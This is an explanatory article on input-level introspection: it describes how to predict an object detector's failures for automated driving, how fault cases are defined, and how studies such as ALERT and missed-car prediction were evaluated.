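# Predicting an object detector's failures from features of the input image

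## Object detectors, silent failures and a second network that watches for them

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a list of the objects in it, each with a box, a class label and a confidence score. Self-driving cars and mobile robots use detectors to locate vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Detectors make mistakes, but nothing in their output identifies those mistakes, and on the road there are no labels to check the output against. In input-level introspection, a second network, the failure predictor, takes features computed from a single image and estimates whether the detector has failed on that image.

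Most of the interest in predicting these failures comes from road safety. In the main survey of the subject, *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman cite a 2018 crash in which an automated Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian with a bicycle after failing to detect and track her correctly. With a timely warning, a vehicle can hand control back to its driver or, at higher levels of automation, carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre" such as stopping. But a failure predictor that raises the alarm too often is also dangerous, because both responses carry risks. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a handover can be hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

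### From a street image to a list of boxes

A detector's first part, the backbone, turns the image into feature maps before the detector proposes any boxes. A feature map is a grid of numbers, called activations, with many channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. ResNet-50, a common backbone, has four stages. For a street photograph 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, the first stage outputs a grid of 320 by 180 cells with 256 channels. Each later stage halves the grid in both directions and doubles the channels, so the last map has 40 by 23 cells and 2,048 channels. Activations in the early maps tend to follow edges and textures, while those in the late maps respond to larger structures, such as a wheel or a head and shoulders. Because the last grid is so coarse, a distant pedestrian 30 pixels wide covers only about one column of its cells.

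Many detectors reduce this loss with a feature pyramid network, which merges the coarse late maps with the finer early ones. The detection head then turns the maps into boxes. *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual designs. In Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, a region proposal network first picks out areas likely to contain an object, and the head then classifies each area and adjusts its box. FCOS, a one-stage detector, skips the proposal step and predicts classes and boxes directly from the cells of the maps.

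Either way, the detector first produces many overlapping candidate boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. It drops the boxes that score below a threshold. It then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the next-highest remaining box. This usually leaves one box per object, but it can also delete the box around a real pedestrian who is walking very close to another. For the example image, suppose the final list holds four boxes labelled "pedestrian" and two labelled "car".

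### Correct, false and missed detections

To grade that list, somebody has to draw the true boxes by hand and compare them with the detector's. The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU falls to 2,000 divided by 6,000, or 0.33.

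*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) follows a common rule that pairs each detection with the true object of the same class that it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. A paired detection is correct, an unpaired detection is a false detection, and an unpaired true object is a missed object. Under this rule, the box shifted by 20 pixels counts as two errors, a false detection and a missed pedestrian.

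Average precision condenses the result for one class into one number. Rank the four pedestrian boxes by confidence, and suppose that the first, second and fourth are correct and the third is false. One of the four real pedestrians has no box. Going down the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real pedestrians found so far:

| Boxes counted | Newest box | Precision | Recall |
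|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | false | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each correct box raises recall by 0.25, and multiplying each increase by the precision at that point gives a total of 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 0.69. The missed pedestrian adds nothing. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve, and some average over several IoU thresholds. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for all classes. If the detector found both cars and reported no false ones, the average precision for cars is 1 and the image's mAP is about 0.84, which is high for an image in which the detector missed a person. Researchers normally compute mAP over a whole dataset. When computed on a single image, as here, it is called per-frame mAP.

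### Why a missed object is silent

This grading is impossible at run time because there are no true boxes to compare with. The detector's own confidence is a reasonable starting point for finding false detections, since each false box has a score that might be low. A missed object has no such score, and the final list is the same whether no cell of the feature maps responded to the object, its candidate fell below the threshold, or non-maximum suppression deleted its box. A score of 0.95 on a parked car does not show whether the detector missed a child behind it. Lowering the threshold would bring back some weak candidates, but it would also add many false ones and would not help where no candidate existed.

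The scores are also poor probabilities for the boxes a detector does produce. Many detectors compute them with the softmax function, which rescales the raw class scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Ferreira and colleagues write that softmax only normalises the scores and often yields overconfident predictions.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) found that a detector's confidence can be a poor warning of failure. They tested CenterPoint, which detects objects in laser scans (LiDAR) instead of camera images, on 6,019 frames, of which 918 contained at least one missed road user. Their baseline was the highest confidence score in each frame, with a low value treated as a sign of failure. Its AUROC was 0.436. AUROC is the probability that a random frame with a failure gets a higher failure score than a random frame without one, so a score of 0.5 is chance and the baseline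 did worse. They think this is probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and the highest score rises with the number of objects.

Confidence scores still carry some information about failures. Keser and Knoll trained a classifier on the scores of two camera-based detectors, over two driving datasets, and reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85. Their sensors and data differ from those of *TRIM*, but training a classifier on the scores probably matters most, because it can learn that certain patterns of scores come from crowded or murky scenes, where misses are common. The classifier has no score for a missed object, so it estimates the difficulty of the scene from the objects that the detector did find.

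### Where a failure predictor can look

A failure predictor can use the raw image, the detector's internal feature maps, its output, or a combination of these. It can also use evidence from outside the detector, such as a second sensor or a record of earlier drives. The surveys largely agree on the trade-offs. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) judge that input monitors work for obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones, that monitors of internal activations give deeper insight but often need a lot of computation, and that output monitors are simple but suffer from the network's overconfidence.

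Ferreira and colleagues also argue that a monitor that uses only the input image is easy to build and maintain separately from the detector, but can mispredict the detector's failures. Two networks trained on the same data need not learn the same features, so an image that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Using the detector's feature maps avoids this problem because the detector itself computed them. However, somebody has to choose which layer to use and how to process it, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidelines for either choice.

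The survey by Yatbaz and colleagues sorts the methods by how they work, into four families:

- Confidence-based methods put a threshold on the detector's confidence or uncertainty, usually after some correction that makes the values more realistic.
- Performance-based methods train a predictor to estimate a quality measure such as mAP, or a drop in it, without access to the true boxes.
- Inconsistency-based methods compare two sensors, two algorithms or two moments in time and treat disagreement as a sign of error.
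- Past-experience methods store how well the system did at a place or in similar conditions, and consult the record when those conditions return.

Input-level introspection belongs to the performance-based family. Inconsistency checking, by contrast, needs more than one image. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) searched for missed cars in two ways. In video, a tracker carried each detected car forward from earlier frames, and a tracked position became a candidate miss if no detection in the current frame overlapped it by at least half. With a stereo camera, they used the measured shift between the left and right images to transfer detections from one view to the other, and any transferred box without a counterpart became a candidate miss.

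Many of these candidates were spurious, since trackers drift and the stereo shift is unreliable for small objects. Ramanagopal and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to identify the real misses using about a dozen simple features of each candidate, including its position, its size and the number of detections around it. They trained it on scenes from a video game and tested it on KITTI, a dataset of real drives. Accepting every candidate gave an average precision of 0.87 for the best of three detectors with the video cue, and the classifier raised it to 0.94. For Faster R-CNN with the stereo cue, the classifier raised it from 0.54 to 0.82.

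These figures are strong, but they measure only how well the method sorts candidates. A car that the detector misses in every frame and in both views never becomes a candidate, so the method can't detect the most persistent failures. A predictor that works from a single image might flag these failures if something about the scene, such as glare or heavy occlusion, correlates with misses. It usually can't locate the missed object, though, because it outputs one score for the whole image.

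### What "input-level" means

In the strict sense, input-level introspection means predicting the detector's failures from the image alone. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in their survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, call this "input validation", where the monitor uses the same input as the perception system but is otherwise separate from it. A wider sense, from the survey by Yatbaz and colleagues, also covers predictors that use features the detector's backbone computes from the image. Yatbaz and colleagues contrast "input-level" methods, which judge a whole image, with "object-level" methods, which look for individual missed objects, so a method can be input-level even if its features come from inside the detector. They therefore class the work by Rahman and colleagues that predicts per-frame mAP from backbone features as input-level, while the 2021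 survey classes it as "activation inspection".

The word "introspection" came to this field from robotics. According to Rahman and colleagues, Grimmett and colleagues (2016) proposed it for a robot classifier's ability to assess its own confidence and so avoid overconfident decisions, and Daftry and colleagues (2016) used "introspective perception" for predicting, from camera input, when a small drone's vision system would fail. Usage still varies, and Schotschneider and colleagues reserve the word for examining a network's internals to understand or debug it.

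Input-level introspection is easy to confuse with uncertainty estimation, which measures how unsure the detector is about its own predictions. In Monte Carlo dropout, for example, the detector processes the same image several times with different neurons randomly switched off, and the spread of the results measures its uncertainty. This requires no examples of past failures, whereas a failure predictor learns from images already labelled by whether the detector failed on them.

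Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs unlike the training data, whether or not the detector fails on them. A detector may work well on a snowy street even if its training data had no snow, and it may miss a pedestrian half hidden behind a van on an ordinary afternoon. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers should grade monitors on whether they catch wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs.

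### Scoring the failure predictor

Grading the failure predictor requires a second set of measures, this time over images instead of boxes. A fault case is an image on which the detector's output is wrong by some stated rule, for example because it contains at least one missed object. Suppose that 20 of 100 test images are fault cases, and that the failure predictor flags every image whose failure score exceeds a chosen threshold:

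| | Flagged | Passed as fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault cases | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Fault-free images | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Recall is the share of fault cases that the predictor flags, 16 of 20, or 0.80. The missed-fault rate is the share it misses, 4 of 20, or 0.20. Precision is the share of flagged images that are fault cases, 16 of 40, or 0.40. The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free images that the predictor flags, 24 of 80, or 0.30. Papers often use "false negative" for both an object that the detector misses and a fault case that the failure predictor fails to flag, so using "missed object" and "missed fault" as separate terms avoids confusion.

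Each of these numbers can mislead when read alone. A predictor that never raised an alarm would be right on 80 of the 100 images but would catch no faults. The confidence baseline in *TRIM* had a recall of 0.984, but it also flagged 99% of the fault-free frames. Precision also depends on how common faults are. If only 2 images in 100 were fault cases, a predictor with the same recall and false-alarm rate would be right in about one alarm out of nineteen.

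All of these figures change with the threshold, but AUROC does not, because it compares scores directly. The 20 fault cases and 80 fault-free images form 1,600 pairs, and if the fault case has the higher score in 1,280 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing methods, but a vehicle has to run at one threshold, so some papers also report the false-alarm rate at 95% recall. This is the share of fault-free images that the predictor flags when the threshold is set low enough to catch 95% of the fault cases. The best version of *TRIM*, a predictor that reads the laser detector's feature maps over several frames, had an AUROC of 0.704. Yatbaz and colleagues report that it raised a false alarm on 76% of the fault-free frames at 95% recall.

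## What counts as a fault case

Researchers use different rules to sort images into fault cases and fault-free images. Some put a threshold on per-frame mAP. Others look for missed objects, either anywhere in the image or only where a miss is most dangerous. The same detector output can be a fault case under one rule and fault-free under another.

### Thresholds on per-frame mAP

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, compute the mAP of every image in an evaluation set and call an image a failure if its mAP is below the k-th percentile. If k is 10, the worst tenth of the images are failures. They leave the choice of k to the application. These labels are relative to each detector's own performance. For a given k, a good detector has as many failures in the evaluation set as a poor one,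 but its cut-off is higher, so an image with an mAP of 0.6 could be a failure for the good detector and a success for the poor one.

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues use a fixed threshold of 0.5 in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*. They attribute it to Rahman and colleagues, who mention a critical threshold of 0.5 in their results but use the percentile in their formal definition.

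Both papers use two classes. Rahman and colleagues keep only "person" and "car", so a missed truck has no effect on the label. Yatbaz and colleagues merge all vehicles into one class and all people into another, so a truck that the detector classifies as a car counts as a correct detection. In a frame that contains both classes, the two have equal weight in the mAP, regardless of how many objects each has.

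As Rahman and colleagues point out, a low mAP can come from false detections and badly placed boxes as well as from missed objects, so one mAP threshold covers all three kinds of error. But Keser and Knoll rejected mAP labels because averaging within a class can hide a single missed object. Two scenes, each with ten cars, one pedestrian and no false detections, show how much it can hide.

In the first scene, the detector finds the pedestrian and six of the ten cars. Precision for cars stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.6, so their average precision is about 0.6. The average precision for people is 1, which makes the frame's mAP about 0.8. The frame therefore passes with four cars missed. It would pass even if the detector missed all ten cars, because its mAP would be (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, and a fault case must have an mAP below 0.5.

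In the second scene, the detector finds all ten cars and misses the pedestrian. The average precision is 1 for cars and 0 for pedestrians, so the mAP is again 0.5 and the frame just passes. A false car reported with higher confidence than any of the real ones would lower the average precision for cars below 1 and make the frame a fault case, though missing the pedestrian did not. Changing the rule to "0.5 or below" would catch this missed pedestrian. But if there were two pedestrians and the detector missed only one, the mAP would be 0.75 and the frame would still pass.

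Under the percentile rule, the labels depend on the rest of the evaluation set. At a cut-off of 0.4 both scenes pass, at 0.6 only the scene with the missed pedestrian fails, and at 0.85 both fail.

A further problem is that many frames contain no pedestrians. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox by Bolya and colleagues for sorting detection errors, pools the detections from every image before computing mAP. A whole dataset normally contains objects of every class, but a single frame often doesn't, and recall for an absent class is zero divided by zero. Rahman and colleagues follow the procedure of COCO, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, whose evaluation code leaves absent classes out of the average. A frame with ten cars, four of them found, then has an mAP of 0.4 and is a fault case. If the frame also contained one pedestrian and the detector found it, the mAP would rise to 0.7 and the frame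 would pass, even though the detector missed the same six cars. Leaving out absent classes also means that detecting a pedestrian in a frame that has none doesn't lower the frame's mAP.

Counting an absent class as 0 or 1 would be no better. With 0, a frame with only cars would have an mAP of at most 0.5, and a single missed car would make it a fault case. With 1, its mAP would be at least 0.5, so it could never be a fault case.

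### Rules that look for missed objects

Keser and Knoll count a frame as an error if at least one annotated object has no matching detection, so a frame in which the detector finds 49 of 50 cars is a fault case.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) applies the same test to people only. An image is unsafe if any person in it has no matching detection with an IoU and a confidence of at least 0.5 each. Under this rule, the scene with the missed pedestrian is unsafe, but the scene with four missed cars is safe.

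In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues narrow the rule by location instead. They consider eight classes of road user, but only in a corridor that extends 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. Because their detector works on laser scans, they match boxes by distance on the ground rather than by IoU. They count an object as missed if no detection of its class has its centre within 3 metres. Under this rule, the scene with four missed cars is a fault case only if at least one of those cars is in the corridor, and the scene with the missed pedestrian is one only if the pedestrian is in the corridor.

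The most detailed labels come from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*. They record a box around each missed object rather than one label per image, and their predictor has to output those boxes. They use KITTI's "hard" evaluation mode but relax its IoU threshold from 0.7 to 0.5. The method could handle several classes, but they apply it only to cars, so the missed pedestrian would have no box in their experiments.

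| Rule | Four cars missed | Pedestrian missed |
|---|---|---|
| Per-frame mAP below 0.5 | fault-free (0.8) | fault-free (0.5) |
| Per-frame mAP below the k-th percentile | depends on the other images | depends on the other images |
| Any missed object | fault | fault |
| Any missed person | fault-free | fault |
| Any miss in the corridor | fault if one of the four is in the corridor | fault if the pedestrian is in the corridor |
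| A box for each missed object | four boxes | one box, or none if only cars count |

The any-missed-object rule is biased towards crowded frames. Suppose a detector has a 5% chance of missing each object, independently of the others. A frame with two objects is then a fault case about 10% of the time, and a frame with twenty objects about 64% of the time. A predictor could score fairly well under this rule just by estimating the number of objects in the frame.

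Per-frame mAP has roughly the opposite bias, because one miss lowers the score far more in a frame with two cars than in a frame with twenty. Rahman and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They tested whether a large number of confident detections is a sign of failure. When the training and test images came from the same dataset, the AUROC was between 0.11 and 0.37, well below chance, so the failures mostly had fewer confident detections than the successes. This may be partly because misses themselves lower the count. Still, the pattern is the reverse of the one Yatbaz and colleagues suspect in *TRIM*, which uses a missed-object rule.

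Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that an all-or-nothing label may be too coarse for some uses, and suggest predicting the number of misses or their location instead. Their own test images contain four people on average, yet an image is labelled unsafe whether the detector misses one face in a crowd or the only person present.

### A fault belongs to an image and a detector together

Fault cases depend partly on the detector, not only on how difficult the image is. Yang and colleagues ran two detectors, SSD and RRC, on the same KITTI images and found that the two missed different objects. They also checked the missed objects against four common explanations: the object is largely hidden, cut off by the edge of the image, at least 50 metres away, or at most 25 pixels tall. For each detector, more than 28% of the misses had none of these explanations.

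The side-by-side comparison has only a handful of pictures, so it can't show how often two detectors disagree. About 28% of the misses fit none of the four descriptions, but most fit at least one, so the scene matters a good deal too. The way detectors work also gives a reason to expect disagreement. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces missed objects to the step of the detector that lost them. The detector may never propose a region that fits the object, or it may propose one and then shift the box away from it. It may misclassify the object as background or as another class. A badly placed box with a higher score may also suppress a good one.

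Detectors of different designs can miss an object at different steps. For a 640 by 480 pixel image, Faster R-CNN passes 1,000 proposals to its second stage, while RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, scores 163,206 candidate boxes. If Faster R-CNN has no proposal for a pedestrian, RetinaNet will therefore almost certainly have a candidate box for them, although it may still classify that box as background.

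Fault labels are valid only for the detector and settings that produced them, so anyone who retrains the detector or changes its confidence threshold has to make the labels again. The threshold is an easily overlooked part of the fault rule. Zimmermann and colleagues accept only detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, whereas Yatbaz and colleagues, in *TRIM*, accept anything above 0.1. Missed-object rules don't penalise the extra false detections that a lower threshold brings, so a detector that covered the image in boxes of every size and class would have almost no fault cases under them.

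### Forgotten cars, shifted boxes and distant objects

Every rule treats the human annotations as correct, but annotators overlook things. Keser and Knoll show two KITTI frames with missing labels, one for some distant vehicles and the other for a bicycle. The detector had found every annotated object in both frames, so they counted as fault-free, and when the failure predictor flagged them, it was scored as raising two false alarms. Keser and Knoll suggest that such alarms may reveal gaps in perception that come from incomplete annotation. That seems generous, because the detector had found the unlabelled objects too. The alarms would be right only if it had missed another unlabelled object.

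An unlabelled car causes more harm under an mAP rule. If a frame has three cars but the annotators labelled only one, the detector may find all three and rank the labelled one last. The other two then count as false detections, so precision is 1/3 when the ranking reaches the labelled car, and the mAP is 0.33. The frame is a fault case even though the detector did nothing wrong. If the detector also misses an unlabelled car, a real fault goes unrecorded under every rule.

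Such errors are common enough to matter. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-annotate KITTI and three other datasets, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each object. On KITTI, the number of objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. This increase overstates the errors, because the new total includes objects in "don't care" regions, which the original dataset marks as areas to ignore. Their stricter count, limited to objects at least 40 pixels tall with a class probability of at least 0.8, includes 961 missing objects, 2,174 misplaced boxes and 479 wrong classes, or about one error for every two of KITTI's 7,481 labelled images. Many of these errors would not change a frame's label, and they probably cluster in busy scenes. But where only one frame in eleven is a fault case, a small number of wrong labels could distort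 the results.

A slightly misplaced box is a different problem, because the detector did respond to the object. For the pedestrian 40 pixels wide in the earlier example, a sideways shift of 13 pixels gives an IoU of 0.51, and 14 pixels gives 0.48. Under the any-missed-object rule, that one pixel turns a fault-free frame into a fault case, though a car would presumably brake for the pedestrian either way. For a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide, the margin is only 4 pixels.

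Averaging over several IoU thresholds, as COCO does, removes the sharp cutoff but can make a frame a fault case when the detector missed nothing. COCO uses ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. If a detector finds every object in a frame, with no false detections, but each box has an IoU of 0.68, the boxes are correct at four thresholds and wrong at six. The mAP is then 0.4, low enough to make the frame a fault case. The 3-metre tolerance in *TRIM* is much more lenient, and probably too lenient for pedestrians, since a box centred on an empty spot 2 metres away counts as finding the person. Yatbaz and colleagues note that their label can't distinguish an undetected object from one with a badly placed box.

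Under the any-missed-object rule, missing a parked car 150 metres away on a side street counts as much as missing a child in front of the bumper. The corridor in *TRIM* excludes the parked car, but it also excludes a child on the pavement 6 metres to the side. Running at 3 metres per second, that child could be in front of the car in two seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. A wider corridor would include the child, but also many harmless misses.

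### How the rule changes the share of fault cases

For a given detector, dataset and box-matching method, the any-missed-object rule always produces at least as many fault cases as the rule that counts only missed people or the rule that counts only misses in the corridor, because every miss those rules count is also a missed object. The percentile rule fixes the share of fault cases in advance.

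The published share of fault cases varies widely because the rules, datasets and detectors differ. With the mAP threshold of 0.5, Yatbaz and colleagues counted about 9% of KITTI frames as fault cases. On BDD100K, a larger and more varied set of American driving images, the same rule and type of detector gave no significant imbalance between fault and non-fault frames. In *TRIM*, 13.5% of the training frames and 15.25% of the test frames were fault cases. Yang and colleagues found 13,265 missed cars in 5,184 KITTI images, about 69% of the labelled images. Their rule is stricter than the mAP rule, but their detector was also much worse on these images because it had been trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and they did not retrain it on KITTI.

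These differences affect the failure predictors' scores. A predictor that catches 80% of fault cases and flags 30% of fault-free frames has an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.33 if one frame in eleven is a fault case, and 0.83 if 69% are. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of fault cases in this way, but it does depend on which frames count as fault cases. When Yatbaz and colleagues varied the matching distance in *TRIM* between 1 and 4 metres, AUROC rose as the matching got stricter, while the false-alarm rate at 95% recall hardly changed.

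Comparisons between papers can therefore mislead even when the rules look alike. On BDD100K, Yatbaz and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.810 for their mAP-based predictor and 0.795 for the method of Rahman and colleagues. The 0.810 is for predicting failures of FCOS, but the 0.795 matches the figure in the 2020 paper, where the fault cases were failures of Faster R-CNN. The difference in labels could easily explain the gap of 0.015. Keser and Knoll avoid this problem by training the competing predictors themselves, on the same labels from the same detectors, so their reported differences between methods are much easier to interpret.

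## Predicting failure from the image alone

In the strict form of input-level introspection, the failure predictor sees the image and nothing else. The case for it has three premises:

1. Recognising that an image is difficult can be easier than giving the right answer for it.
2. Difficulty leaves visible traces in the image, such as glare, blur or clutter.
3. A separate network can learn from examples which traces go with failure, without knowing how the detector works.

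The main thesis of *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) is that an image's difficulty is easier to judge than the correct answer. In a dark, blurred photograph, the blur is obvious even when nobody could tell whether the shape by the kerb is a pedestrian or a bin. But this only covers images that are hard in a general way. A detector may also miss a cyclist in a sharp, well-lit photograph because its training data had few cyclists seen from behind. To predict that failure, the second network would have to recognise cyclists from behind, which the detector can't do.

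The evidence is mixed on whether difficulty leaves visible traces in the image. Yang and colleagues found that more than 28% of missed cars fit none of the four usual explanations, such as occlusion. They conclude from this that no list of hand-picked features can describe missed objects properly, and that a network should learn the features itself. The figure is weaker support for this than it seems, because it depends on the thresholds they chose. A car 49 metres away and 26 pixels tall fits none of the four explanations, though it is both distant and small. And if some misses leave no trace in the image, learned features will predict them no better than hand-picked ones.

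This method treats the detector as a black box and needs it only to produce the training labels, so it also works when a supplier keeps the detector's internals secret. At run time, the predictor can reject a bad image before the detector processes it. The disadvantage is that the predictor has no information about what the detector did with the image. A fixed detector's output is determined by the image, so a large enough predictor could in principle learn to imitate the detector. But predictors are usually small and trained on a few thousand images, so they mostly estimate how often the detector fails on similar images.

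### ALERT and a drone in a forest

Researchers first tried the idea on vision systems other than object detectors. Zhang and colleagues tested their predictor, ALERT, on systems that label every pixel of an image with a class (semantic segmentation), find the points where parallel lines in a room converge (vanishing points), or estimate how memorable a photograph is.

The same procedure is used in each case. The system is run on images with known answers, and its accuracy on each one is recorded. Every image is then described with 14 general-purpose features that were in use before deep learning became dominant, including colour, texture, the directions of edges, and "gist", a coarse summary of the scene's layout. These features are used to train a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary separating two classes by the widest margin. Where accuracy is a number, such as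 the share of correctly labelled pixels, the regression version is used instead. Half of the images are used for training and half for testing.

The evaluation of ALERT sorts the test images by predicted reliability, discards the least reliable ones and measures the vision system's accuracy on the rest. A predictor at chance level would leave the accuracy unchanged, and ALERT did significantly better than chance. The images it rejected also make sense. Among pictures taken by a ground robot, it flagged those with strong shadows or bad exposure. On PASCAL, it rated images with isolated objects as more reliable than complex ones with many small regions.

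However, when a system had its own confidence measure, that measure often predicted failure better than ALERT did. Adding the two scores worked better than using either alone, so the image features contain some information that the confidence measure lacks. ALERT's advantage over chance was smallest for memorability, where the system under test already used many of the same features. This suggests that a failure predictor works best when it has information the original system lacks.

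Zhang and colleagues also scored the systems with 1 point for a right answer, minus 0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. They report that ALERT raised the score up to sevenfold, but this is impossible under their settings. They count 65% of the images as handled correctly, so a system that always answers averages 0.475 points per image, and even a perfect failure predictor could raise that only to 0.65.

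In another experiment, on classifiers for visual attributes such as whether a person is wearing sunglasses, ALERT predicted failures better than the classifiers' confidence did on most of the four datasets. This version took its features from the classifiers' outputs, so it didn't rely on the image alone. It was also trained on categories missing from the attribute classifiers' training data, which may explain much of its advantage.

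Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, replaced the hand-made features with a convolutional network and put the predictor on a small drone that flew through dense forest, estimating the distance to the trees with a single forward-facing camera. The network had one stream for the current frame and another for optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel over several frames, so this is not strictly single-image prediction. A linear support vector machine turned the combined features into a failure score between 0 and 1.

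The labels required no human annotation. During data collection, the drone also carried a stereo camera, which measures depth more reliably than a single camera. Daftry and colleagues used the stereo result as the truth to check which candidate flight paths the single-camera system had correctly judged clear or blocked in each frame. The frame's label was the share of correct judgements. They collected 60,000 images and kept 10,000 for validation, in continuous sequences so that near-identical neighbouring frames were not split between training and validation.

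In flight, a score above 0.5 triggered a few seconds of sideways or vertical movement to get a better view. With this safeguard, the drone flew about 1,000 metres on average before its pilot had to intervene, significantly further than without it. The alerts came on overexposed frames, during sharp rotations and over open ground, which was new to the system. The experiment didn't test the same manoeuvres triggered at random, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from well-timed alerts rather than the manoeuvres themselves.

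The offline results are more informative. Daftry and colleagues compared their predictor with the uncertainty estimates of three depth estimators. Their predictor did better, and the least accurate estimator's uncertainty predicted failure at close to chance. This is the opposite of the usual result for ALERT. One plausible reason is that depth uncertainty was a poor signal, which left more room for improvement.

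### Drawing boxes around missed cars

ALERT and the drone's predictor give one score for a whole image. Yang and colleagues built their predictor specifically for an object detector, to locate each object the detector missed. They used SSD, an early one-stage detector.

They used only the KITTI images in which SSD had missed at least one car, 70% of them for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The predictor then works as follows:

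1. It resizes the image to 720 by 300 pixels and passes it through MobileNet, a small backbone designed to need little computation. This backbone belongs to the predictor and has no connection to SSD.
2. It joins three of MobileNet's feature maps, which have different resolutions. The finer maps help to locate small objects, and the coarser ones help to identify them.
3. A region branch marks the part of the image that contains all the missed cars. Missed cars cover only about 2% of the pixels, so during training the other two branches learn only from this region, through a loss function designed for the purpose.
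4. A centre branch gives each cell of the grid a score for whether the centre of a missed car lies there.
5. A size branch estimates the height and width of a missed car centred on each cell.
6. The predictor keeps the cells with a centre score above 0.5, draws a box of the estimated size around each and removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression.

On the KITTI test images, the predictor found 1,703 of the 1,933 missed cars (88.10%) and produced 375 false boxes, so 81.95% of its boxes matched a missed car. With a looser IoU threshold of 0.3, which may be enough for a warning, these figures rise slightly, to 89.74% of missed cars found and 83.71% of boxes matched. But every test image contained at least one missed car, so the figures don't measure how often the predictor would raise a false alarm on images with no missed cars.

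Yang and colleagues also added the predicted boxes to SSD's output and measured how much the combined detections improved. On the KITTI test images, recall rose from 35% to 89%, and precision rose from 89% to 92%. They repeated this on KITTI's tracking dataset and on two datasets that look quite different, nuScenes (real city driving) and GTA92 (scenes from a video game), without retraining the predictor:

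| Test images | Gain in F1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| KITTI, held-out images | 40.2 |
| KITTI tracking | 43.1 |
| nuScenes | 8.2 |
| GTA92 | 4.8 |

### Is it just a second detector?

One could object that a network that can locate missed cars is simply another car detector. This objection is hard to dismiss because the network predicts a centre and a size for each object, a method Yang and colleagues took from some ordinary detectors. The main difference is that its labels cover only the missed cars.

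The difference in training data strengthens the objection. The predictor was trained on street scenes from KITTI, while SSD was trained only on PASCAL VOC. SSD missed 1,982 of the 3,058 cars in the test images, about 65%, so any network trained on street scenes had many missed cars to find.

The predictor's precision does show that it learned something about SSD. Drawing a perfect box around every car would have given a precision of only 65%, the share of cars that SSD missed, but the predictor's precision was 82%. SSD had found 1,076 cars, and the predictor drew only 375 false boxes. Even if all of those were on cars that SSD had found, the predictor didn't box about two thirds of the cars SSD found. A plain car detector good enough to find 88% of the missed cars would almost certainly have boxed most of the easier cars that SSD found too.

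The network may have learned something quite simple, though. This version of SSD shrinks every image to 300 by 300 pixels, which squeezes KITTI's wide images badly, so SSD probably finds large, nearby cars and misses small ones. A network could then reach high precision by boxing small cars and ignoring large ones. Missing small cars would be a real pattern in SSD's failures, but many other detectors would share it.

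The gains in F1 are much weaker evidence of introspection. When the two sets of boxes are merged, non-maximum suppression removes most duplicates, so boxing a car that SSD has already found lowers F1 only slightly. The gain therefore mainly measures how many extra cars a network trained on KITTI can find. Higher resolution probably explains only a small part of it. When Yang and colleagues trained the predictor on 300 by 300 pixel images, the size of SSD's input, its precision and recall fell by nearly 10%. The newer training data is the most likely source of most of the gain.

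Three controls would help to separate the two explanations, and the paper includes none of them:

- Train the same network on all the cars in the same KITTI images and merge its boxes with SSD's. If the gain is as large, learning from SSD's failures added nothing to detection.
- Train the predictor on SSD's misses and test it on those of another detector. If it does equally well, it has learned which cars are hard in general, and not which ones SSD misses.
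- Retrain SSD on KITTI first, and then train a predictor on the misses that remain.

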